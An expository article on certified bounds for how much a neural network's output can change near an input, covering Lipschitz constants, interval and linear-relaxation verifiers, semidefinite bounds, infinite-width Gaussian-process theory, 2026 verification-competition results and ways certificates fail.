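# Certified bounds on how much a neural network's output can change near an input, and what infinite-width theory adds to them

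## What a bound on local output change says

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes another list, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. In many trained networks, a change to the input too small for a person to see can shift these scores enough to change the predicted class. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out, because a test gives no information about perturbations that nobody tried (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

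A certificate is a proved upper bound on how far the output can move while the input stays inside a small region. Some certificates hold with certainty, while others hold only with a stated probability, whose meaning can differ greatly between certificates.

### The region, the output change and the Lipschitz constant

Let f be the network and d the number of values in its input. The test point x* is the input of interest, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and the input region T is the set of inputs around x* that the bound must cover. T is usually a box, where each input value can change independently by up to ε, or a ball, which contains every input within Euclidean distance ε of x*. The output change is the largest value of |f(x) − f(x*)| over all x in T. For a network with several outputs, one either measures the difference with a norm or treats each output separately.

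Many certificates bound how fast the output can change. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of the region T. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines it for any choice of input and output norms. If the constant is L and every point of T is within ε of x*, the output changes by at most L·ε from its value at x*.

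A Lipschitz constant is usable only if its norms are stated. Take a 28-by-28 image x*, so that d = 784, and let every pixel change by up to 0.1. The allowed inputs form a box whose corners lie at Euclidean distance 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from x*. A Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore limits the output change to 2.8 over the box, compared with 0.1 over a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1.

*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) uses a second definition, which fixes one of the two points at x* and lets only the other vary. The two definitions differ even for a single ReLU, the common hidden unit that computes max(0, x). Let x* = −1 and let T be the interval from −3 to 1. The largest ratio of output change to distance from x* is 1/2, reached at x = 1. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a bound of 1, which is exactly the true output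 change. The two-point constant is 1, because the unit has slope 1 between 0 and 1, so it gives a bound of 2. The constant anchored at x* is never larger than the two-point constant, and it is enough for a statement about x* alone.

### From output change to an unchanged label

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin at x* is the gap between that score and the second-highest. Suppose a certificate shows that no score moves by more than B anywhere in T. The winning score can then fall by at most B and a rival can rise by at most B, so the gap shrinks by at most 2B. If the margin exceeds 2B, the label is the same everywhere in T. For example, if the top two scores are 4.0 for "stop sign" and 2.5 for "speed limit", the margin is 1.5. A bound of 0.7 guarantees the label, since 2B is 1.4. With a bound of 0.8, 2B is 1.6, so the certificate doesn't establish whether the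 label changes.

The factor of 2 assumes that the winner falls while the rival rises, which may not happen in the same place, or at all. It is often better to bound the difference of the two scores directly. Let c be the predicted class, let j be a rival, and let L_j be the Lipschitz constant of f_c − f_j. At distance r from x*, this difference has dropped by at most L_j·r, so it stays positive as long as

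r < (f_c(x*) − f_j(x*)) / L_j.

The smallest of these ratios over all rivals is a radius within which no input changes the label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove this for a range of norms in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They also limit the certified radius to at most R when L_j is a local constant, valid only within distance R of x*. For example, if the smallest ratio is 0.8 but the constant used to compute it is valid only out to distance 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5.

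When only one constant L is available for the whole vector of scores, Brau and colleagues show that dividing the margin by L·√2 gives a valid radius in the Euclidean norm. They also warn that this radius establishes only that a prediction is stable. A network that is confidently wrong at x* can be certified to stay wrong throughout the neighborhood.

### Sound, tight and vacuous bounds, and what attacks add

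A bound is sound if it is never smaller than the true output change, tight if it is also not much larger, and vacuous if it is too large to rule out anything of interest. If a network outputs a probability, a bound of 1 is sound for every region but vacuous. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the question. A bound of 0.8 was useless for the label of the stop sign above, but it might be adequate for an engineer who needs a predicted temperature to stay within one degree.

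An attack searches T for an input that changes the output as much as possible, and the change it finds is a lower bound on the largest change over T. If an attack finds a change of 0.3 and a certificate gives an upper bound of 0.9, the largest change is between the two, so the certificate overestimates it by at most 0.6. A better search may raise the lower bound, and a better proof may lower the upper bound. An attack's failure to find a large change does not prove that there isn't one.

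Many papers measure robustness by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which reverses the direction of the bounds but not their content. An attack then gives an upper bound, because it finds a perturbation that changes the label, and a certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no perturbation below a certain size can.

A third kind of number is an estimate of a bound. Weng and colleagues introduced one called CLEVER. They compute the network's gradient at randomly sampled points near x* and use extreme value statistics to estimate the largest gradient in the region. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample uses a staircase function to round each input value to one of 255 steps before passing it to an ordinary, fragile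 network. The rounding hardly affects the network's output, but a staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are all zero and the network scores as extremely robust. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function continuous, as CLEVER requires, and the samples still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough.

Soundness is proved for a mathematical description of the network, and most proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters for a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. On three normally trained image classifiers, at the usual perturbation sizes, he found no nearby image that contradicted a certificate. He then altered the classifier for handwritten digits by adding a bias of one million to every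 unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic the large intermediate values cause rounding errors, and Murray found false certificates for 24 of those images. The practical risk therefore looks small for an honestly trained network, but real if the weights come from someone with a motive to produce false certificates.

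### Four things that "99%" can refer to

A certificate that holds "with probability 99%" is informative only if the reader knows what is random. Four sources of randomness are common, and they support different conclusions about the particular network in use.

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution is both correctly classified and safe from perturbations of a given size. This measure describes a fixed network, but it averages over inputs. A network with 99% robust accuracy can still be completely fragile at a particular input x*, so a user who needs to know about x* needs a certificate for that point. A related version draws the input at random from T itself, in which case 99% means that the output stays close on 99% of the region. That gives some assurance against random sensor noise but very little against an adversary,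 who will search for the remaining 1%.

In randomized smoothing, the probability attached to a certificate comes from the noise the certifier samples. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and outputs the class that wins the majority of votes. The size of the majority determines a radius within which the vote cannot change. The certifier cannot compute the majority exactly, so it estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies. A confidence of 99% is the probability that this estimate does not lead to a false certificate. More samples can reduce the probability of failure but require more computation. The guarantee is specific to the network and input in use, but it covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network without noise.

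Before training, a network's weights are random. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves that, for a fixed input and in the limit of very wide layers, the nearest change of label is with high probability at least a certain distance away. That probability is over the draw of the weights, so it describes a population of networks, any one of which either has a nearby change of label or does not. The result also describes untrained networks, which nobody deploys, and training moves the weights away from their initial distribution.

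**The weights are drawn from a posterior.** A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and conditioning that distribution on the training data gives the posterior. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines probabilistic robustness as the posterior probability that a sampled network maps every point of T into a set of safe outputs. This is a clear improvement on the previous case because it applies to trained networks. If the user draws one network from the posterior and deploys it, a probabilistic robustness of 99% means that, before the draw, there was a 99% chance of getting a safe one.

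Most users of Bayesian networks, though, average the outputs over the posterior. The average needs its own certificate, which Wicker and colleagues treat separately as decision robustness, because it can change even when most of the networks' outputs do not. If the outputs of 99% of the networks stay fixed but those of the other 1% all move by 1,000 in the same direction, the average moves by 10. Exact posteriors are impractical to compute for most networks, so the 99% usually refers to an approximate posterior.

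One certificate can contain more than one of these probabilities. The method in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) samples networks from the posterior and checks each one on T. Its result has the form "with confidence 95%, at least 99% of the posterior is safe", where the 95% refers to the certifier's samples and the 99% to the weights. Wicker and colleagues compute bounds on the second probability that always hold, so their result needs no confidence level.

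### Why a bound at each point is not a bound over the region

When the weights are random, each point of T can have a high probability of being safe while the probability that all of them are safe is low. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. Suppose the outputs at ten points are independent and each point is safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten are safe is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197, so there is about an 80% chance that at least one is unsafe. For all ten to be safe with probability 99%, each would have to be safe with probability about 99.9%.

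The two statements differ in the order of their parts. The weak one fixes x first and then bounds the probability that the output at x moves by more than a tolerance δ. The strong one bounds

P(there is an x in T with |f(x) − f(x*)| > δ),

and here the x may depend on which network came out of the draw. An adversary who can inspect the network before choosing an input is in exactly this position, so a certificate has to be of the strong kind.

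The example doesn't require independence, but the probability that all ten outputs are safe depends on it. If the outputs always failed together, that probability would stay at 0.85. Without knowing how they depend on one another, we can only bound the probability of at least one failure by adding the ten failure probabilities, which gives 1.5 and is therefore uninformative. A box or a ball contains infinitely many points, so adding failure probabilities gives no useful bound there either. However, outputs at neighboring inputs tend to vary together, so a region behaves like a limited number of separate points. For Gaussian processes, there are inequalities that use this to bound the supremum.

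A guarantee for a whole region extends less far than one for a single direction. De Palma and colleagues derive both kinds for random networks whose input values are of order one. Along a single direction fixed in advance, the predicted label stays the same with high probability out to a distance that grows like √d, where d is the input dimension. For the whole Euclidean ball, the guaranteed radius stays constant as d grows, up to logarithmic factors.

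### Wide networks as Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean and kernel determine it completely. The mean gives the average value at each input, and the kernel K(x, y) gives the covariance between the values at x and y. The kernel also determines how much the function tends to vary between two inputs, since the difference between the values at x and y has variance K(x, x) − 2K(x, y) + K(y, y). The square root of this variance is the kernel distance between x and y.

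Neural networks come into this because a very wide one with random weights is approximately a Gaussian process. The argument is easiest with one hidden layer, the case that Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, set out. Leaving aside a constant added at the end, the network is

f(x) = a₁φ(g₁(x)) + … + a_mφ(g_m(x)).

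Here m is the width, each g_r(x) is a weighted sum of the input values plus a bias, φ is the activation function (ReLU, for example), and the a_r are the output weights. At initialization all the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and the output weights have variance τ²/m.

Fix an input x. The output is then a sum of m independent random terms, all with the same distribution and each of them small when m is large. The central limit theorem states that such a sum is close to Gaussian, whatever the individual terms look like. The factor 1/m in the variance keeps the total from growing with the width. Now take a second input y. The same hidden units feed both outputs, so the outputs are correlated, and the version of the theorem for vectors makes the pair jointly Gaussian. The same goes for any finite list of inputs. As m grows without limit, the network therefore approaches a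 Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel

K(x, y) = τ² · E[φ(g(x)) φ(g(y))],

where the expectation runs over the random weights of a single hidden unit. This is the infinite-width limit. Similar limits exist for deep networks, convolutional networks and transformers.

For example, take ReLU units with τ² = 2, and two inputs x* and y for which g(x*) and g(y) have variance 1 and correlation 0.99. Then K(x*, x*) = K(y, y) = 1 and K(x*, y) ≈ 0.990, so the kernel distance is about 0.14. The difference between the two outputs is Gaussian with this standard deviation, so they differ by more than 0.5 in roughly one draw of the weights in 3,000. This calculation depends on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, not their particular values, but it applies only to one y and to an infinitely wide network with random weights.

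### Three steps from the limit to a deployed network

Each of those restrictions has to go before the calculation certifies anything in use.

The first step is to go from infinite to finite width. A network with 1,000 hidden units is only close to a Gaussian process, so Cardelli and colleagues describe their analysis as exact for Gaussian processes and approximate for networks. To certify a network, one has to prove how large the difference can be and add it to the bound. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), which deals with tampered training labels, gives certificates that are exact only at infinite width. For a smallest layer of width w, the error in these certificates is of order (ln w)/√w, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in w. Without the constant factor, one can't calculate the error for a particular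 network. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) avoids the infinite-width limit by bounding the derivatives of finite random networks directly.

The second step is to go from a finite list of inputs to all points of the region at once. The central limit theorem covers any finite list, but Wiederhold and colleagues stress that this does not amount to convergence as functions. A finite network could agree with its limit at every input on the list and still have a spike between two of them. Making the list longer does not by itself solve this, since the available error bounds tend to weaken as inputs are added.

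The third step, training, is probably the hardest. Deployed weights come from gradient descent on data. One way to account for the data is to condition the Gaussian process on it, which yields another Gaussian process with a new mean and kernel, but a network trained by gradient descent is in general not a draw from that posterior. The other way is to follow gradient descent itself, in a regime where a very wide network's weights hardly move from their starting values. Theorists established some time ago that networks trained in this regime also approach a Gaussian process as the width grows, but *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) still describes explicit error bounds at finite width as scarce.

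## Bounding a given network for every input in the region

Once training has fixed the weights, a network is an ordinary function, so a certificate can hold with certainty for every input in T. The fastest method computes only one matrix norm per layer, while the slowest can run for days on one input. The tightness of the bounds depends largely on how well the method tracks the dependence between units.

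A network with two hidden units is small enough to compare them by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

Let x* = (1, 0), where y = 0, and let each input move by up to 0.1. Both units then receive values between 0.8 and 1.2. These are all positive, so the ReLUs have no effect and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The largest true change in output over the box is therefore 0.2.

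### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never moves two values farther apart. The Lipschitz constant of a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_N is therefore at most

‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖.

In the example, both matrices have Euclidean norm √2, so the bound on the constant is 2. The corners of the box lie at Euclidean distance 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.141 from x*, which gives a certificate of 2 × 0.141 ≈ 0.283.

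The constant is exact here because the gradient of 2x₂ has length 2, so all of the excess comes from measuring a box with a Euclidean norm. In deep networks the constant is usually the bigger problem, and Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, call the product highly conservative. The product is accurate only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. If misalignment adds a factor of 1.5 at each of 20 layers, the bound is about 3,300 times too large. The product also doesn't depend on x* or T, so it stays the same even where the network is flat.

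### Propagating intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, the values before the activation have

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. Applying the ReLU to both endpoints gives the intervals for the next layer. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

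In the example, the half-widths of 0.1 become 0.2 for each hidden unit, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Their difference lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the certificate is 0.4, twice the true change. Reaching y = 0.4 would take h₁ = 1.2, which requires x₁ = 1.1, and h₂ = 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.9. The intervals don't capture that both units depend on the same x₁, and in a deep network this kind of loss recurs at every layer.

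### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

Linear relaxation keeps that information by bounding each unit with a linear function instead of two constants. The best-known version is CROWN. Let z be the value that enters a ReLU unit and let l and u be bounds on z over T. There are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active and h = z.
- If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and h = 0.
- Otherwise the unit can switch, and αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α between 0 and 1.

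The upper line in the last case joins the values of the ReLU at l and u. The lower line passes through the origin.

To find an upper bound on y, one starts at the output and works backward. Each h with a positive weight gives way to its upper line, and each h with a negative weight to its lower line. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and repeating the step eventually leaves a linear function of the input, y ≤ a·x + k. Its largest value over a box of half-width ε is

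a·x* + k + ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

For a Euclidean ball, the length of the vector a replaces the sum. Applying the same procedure layer by layer gives the bounds l and u for the hidden units.

In the example both units are always active, so the substitution gives y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂). The x₁ terms cancel and the certificate is 0.2, which is exact.

A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the optimization can stop at any time. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest tools in the field combine this kind of bound with branch and bound, and run both on graphics processors.

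### Semidefinite bounds on the Lipschitz constant

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, improves on the product of norms by treating all layers together. Take any two inputs and write Δ for the difference they cause in a quantity. For a ReLU unit, Δh always lies between 0 and Δz, which means that Δh(Δh − Δz) ≤ 0. LipSDP looks for a number F and a nonnegative multiplier λ_j for each unit j such that

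‖Δx‖² + Σ λ_j Δh_j(Δh_j − Δz_j) − F‖Δy‖² ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and Δh, including combinations that the network can't produce. In the actual network the sum is never positive, so the inequality implies F‖Δy‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖². The Lipschitz constant is then at most 1/√F. The left side is a quadratic form, so the condition states that a certain matrix is positive semidefinite. Finding the largest F is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which standard solvers exist.

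For the two-unit network the best choice is λ = 1 for both units, which allows F = 1/4 and gives a constant of 2. This matches the product of norms, so the certificate over the box remains 0.283. The advantage appears in a different network with one input,

r(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of norms gives √2 × √2 = 2, while LipSDP gives 1, because it takes into account that the slopes of the two units subtract.

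The drawback is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every hidden unit and therefore grows with depth. ECLipsE, a faster successor, goes through the layers one at a time. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, let Λ_i be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers in layer i. The condition is equivalent to a recursion,

X₀ = I, X_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i X_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i,

in which every X_i has to be positive definite, and so does X_{N−1} − F·W_NᵀW_N at the end. ECLipsE chooses Λ_i for one layer, computes X_i and moves on, so its running time grows linearly with depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its memory use does not grow with depth at all. A variant called ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small optimization with a formula, at some cost in tightness.

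All of these constants are global. Xu and Sivaranjani's newer method narrows the range of slopes for each unit to those that can occur in T. If T is the interval from 2 to 3, for example, both units of r have slope 1 throughout, and the bound on the constant falls from 1 to 0. In their experiments on very small regions, their bounds were close to the norm of the network's derivative at the center, which is the smallest value a sound bound could have.

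### How units that can switch create the gap

Linear relaxation was exact in the two-unit example because neither unit could change state. Around almost any x*, no unit changes state if the region T is small enough. The network is then linear on T, so its gradient at x* determines how much the output can change there. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes more generally that local Lipschitz constants are easy to compute for sufficiently small radii, whereas propagated bounds become uninformative on large regions.

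Now move x* to (0.1, 0) and keep the same box around it. Both units receive values between −0.1 and 0.3, so both can switch. The true output change is still 0.2. For h₁ the upper line is 0.75z + 0.075, and the upper bound on y becomes

0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.075 − α(x₁ − x₂).

The largest value of this expression over the box is 0.3 for α = 0 and 0.25 for α = 1. The best choice, α = 0.75, lowers it to 0.225. No slope can lower it further, because the upper line lies above the ReLU. At the input (0.1, 0.1), for instance, h₁ is 0.2 but the line's value is 0.225.

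| Bound on the output change | x* = (1, 0) | x* = (0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Euclidean norms | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Intervals | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Linear relaxation with the best α | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| LipSDP | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| True value | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Interval bounds improve at the second point because the ReLUs cut off the negative part of the range. In linear relaxation, every unit that can switch adds an error that later layers can magnify.

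The number of such units depends on both the size of T and how the network represents its function. ReluSplitter, a tool that Ladner and colleagues include among the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which units that used to be stable can switch. We can reproduce the effect at x* = (1, 0) by setting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and replacing h₁ with 1 + ReLU(z₁ − 1) − ReLU(1 − z₁), which equals z₁. After the same change to h₂, every output on T is unchanged, but the best linear relaxation gives 0.3 instead of 0.2.

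### Branch and bound

Branch and bound tightens the bound by picking a unit that can switch and treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. In each case the unit is linear, so its relaxation has no error. The larger of the two resulting bounds holds for all of T. If that isn't tight enough, the algorithm splits the worse case again.

At x* = (0.1, 0), one split on h₁ is enough to get the exact upper bound. If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂, and choosing α = 1 for h₂ gives y ≤ 2x₂ ≤ 0.2. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y cannot be positive. The upper bound is therefore 0.2. Splitting on h₂ instead would leave the upper bound at 0.225, but it gives the matching lower bound of −0.2.

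The β-CROWN refinement also uses the fact that each case covers only part of T. In a case where z ≥ 0, adding βz to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, and a good β can lower the bound's maximum over the box. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023) contributed cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that every real behavior of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. Both techniques are now in α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier.

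One can also split the box T itself. This works well for networks with few inputs, but with thousands of pixels there are too many directions to split. Agate, an early prototype in the 2026 competition, combined plain intervals with input splitting, and 247 of its 254 proofs were for networks with only 5 or 30 inputs.

A mixed-integer program hands the case distinctions to a general solver. Each unit that can switch gets a variable s that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

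h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ us, h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

These force h to equal ReLU(z), so the solver can find the exact output change. Jordan and Dimakis use a mixed-integer program to compute exact local Lipschitz constants. Even an exact constant can overestimate the output change if the norm used to measure input distance does not match the shape of the region. At x* = (0.1, 0), the exact constant for Euclidean distance is 2 and the corners of the box are about 0.141 away, so the bound is 0.283. If distance is instead the largest change in any single coordinate, the exact constant is still 2, but the whole box is within distance 0.1, so the bound is 0.2.

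### Why an exact answer is hard

With k units that can switch, there may be 2ᵏ cases to examine. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), and Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, according to Xu and Sivaranjani. An algorithm that solved either problem quickly for every network could also be used to quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

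The classic problem in this class is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Edoardo Manino contributed a competition benchmark that encodes such sets of clauses as ReLU networks. A variant of the encoding turns 3-SAT into a question about output change.

Give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, the unit ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let V be the sum of these units over all c clauses. At inputs of 0 and 1, V counts the false clauses. Two more units per variable can compute min(x, 1 − x), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Let U be the sum of these values, and let the network's output be

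f = ReLU(1 − V − cU).

An assignment that satisfies every clause has V = 0 and U = 0, so f = 1. If there is no such assignment, f is 0 on the whole box. When every input is 0 or 1, V ≥ 1, so f = 0. Moving away from such a point can lower V by at most c times the total distance moved, and the term cU cancels that decrease. At the center of the box, where every input is 1/2, f is 0 in either case. The output change around the center is therefore 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that always estimated this change quickly to within 0.4 would solve 3-SAT quickly.

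The proof concerns the worst case, in which the region spans the full range of every input and the network is built to be difficult. Trained networks on small regions can be much easier to bound.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best public record of this. Each problem consists of a network, an input region, a property and a time limit, and a verifier either proves the property or gives a counterexample. To certify a bound B on the output change, one can check whether |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ B for every x in T, then repeat with other values of B.

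The competition is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN came first again, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, finished close behind.

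The results also give a rough idea of what branch and bound adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, ran an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branch and bound, and produced 544 proofs. The comparison somewhat understates what linear relaxation can do, because SuperSimple entered fewer benchmarks and the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve.

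The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
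| Residual network, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying small networks has become much faster. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its questions range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers made them shallow and replaced one type of layer to make verification easier. Even so, more than a third of the questions about them remained unresolved when each pixel could change by at most 1/255.

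The size of the region also needs checking. In a benchmark on indoor robot vision, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 questions about camera movement, but the movements were only about a hundredth of a millimeter or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A certificate for such a region is correct, but it covers far less movement than a real robot's vibration causes.

### Training a network to be certifiable

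Certified training puts the bound into the training objective. The simplest version propagates a box around each training image through the network to get the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. It then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the image correctly even with these scores. More recent methods, such as MTL-IBP, mix the loss on these scores with the loss on inputs from an attack, because the first loss alone is very strict.

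This changes both the network's function and how the network represents it. On the box around (1, 0), the two-unit network computes 2x₂. The single-unit network 2·ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 2 computes the same function there, but interval arithmetic gives it a bound of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the two-unit network. Certified training favors the single-unit form because it has no terms that must cancel.

Training a network for certification lowers its ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for seven-layer convolutional networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proves that the label cannot change. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel moving by up to 2/255, ordinary accuracy was 83.5% and certified accuracy was 66.0%. For a region four times as wide, 8/255, the figures fell to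 57.2% and 35.5%. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, they were 41.2% and 27.8%. Networks trained only for accuracy routinely exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, so ordinary accuracy is several points lower with training for the narrower region and more than 30 points lower with training for the wider one.

Some of the missing certified accuracy may be due to the verifier's time limit. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. The verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on 14.3% of the questions for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. Counting every timeout as a success would put the wider network ahead, 74.6% to 72.6%, so these results do not establish which network is more robust.

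Another approach limits the Lipschitz constant during training, either layer by layer or with a condition like LipSDP's. The certificate then follows from the margin with almost no further computation, but the constraint restricts which functions the network can learn.

### How a certificate fails

Evaluating the network at a single input can refute a certificate. Suppose someone certifies that the output of the two-unit network changes by at most 0.15 around (1, 0). At the input (1, 0.1), h₁ is 1.1 and h₂ is 0.9, so y = 0.2 and the certificate is false, whatever method produced it. Running an attack against every certificate takes little computation and is a way to look for such inputs.

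It is easy to use a Lipschitz constant for the wrong norm. Around (1, 0), h₁ alone has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of √2. Multiplying this by 0.1 gives about 0.141, which correctly bounds the change in h₁ over a Euclidean ball of that radius. The bound fails for the box, because h₁ rises by 0.2, from 1 to 1.2, at the corner (1.1, 0.1).

A region can also be the wrong size because its radius is in the wrong units. Many image pipelines divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.1 in a pixel then becomes a change of 0.4 at the network's input. If the certifier uses a radius of 0.1 at the network's input, it covers only a quarter of the intended range. An attack exposes this error only if it perturbs the original image and runs the full pipeline.

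The region is harder to define for text. The competition's text benchmark generates rewordings of a sentence, converts each into a list of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box around them. A proof then covers every point in the box. But a rewording that the benchmark didn't generate may fall outside the box, in which case the proof won't cover it.

The theorem behind a certified bound is occasionally wrong. The original version of LipSDP had multipliers for pairs of units as well as for single units. Other researchers found counterexamples to the pairwise version, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only the single-unit multipliers. The pairwise multipliers were valid only if equal changes in two units' inputs always produced equal changes in their outputs. The function r(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is a counterexample. As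 x goes from 0 to 1, the inputs of both units rise by 1, but only the first unit's output changes. Under the false assumption, the changes in the two outputs would always cancel, and the method would certify a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to zero. The true constant is at least 1, because r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

Software errors are harder to find, because nobody knows the right answer to difficult questions. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images on which their attack succeeded, and the competition penalizes a claimed proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT therefore received full marks, but this is not evidence that its proofs are sound. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this problem by planting counterexamples that standard attacks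 rarely find. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN received one. These numbers are upper limits on the false proofs, since tools are also penalized for claiming a counterexample without supplying a valid one.

Some tools also report results that are not proofs. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimization, and declares a property true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as unsound, yet the competition awarded the tool points for 204 of them. NNV can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A user therefore has to know which mode of a tool produced a result.

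Careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding errors don't invalidate the proof about the network in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point out that the deployed network, which runs in floating-point arithmetic, is a different function. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. Parallel hardware may change the order of operations from one run to the next.

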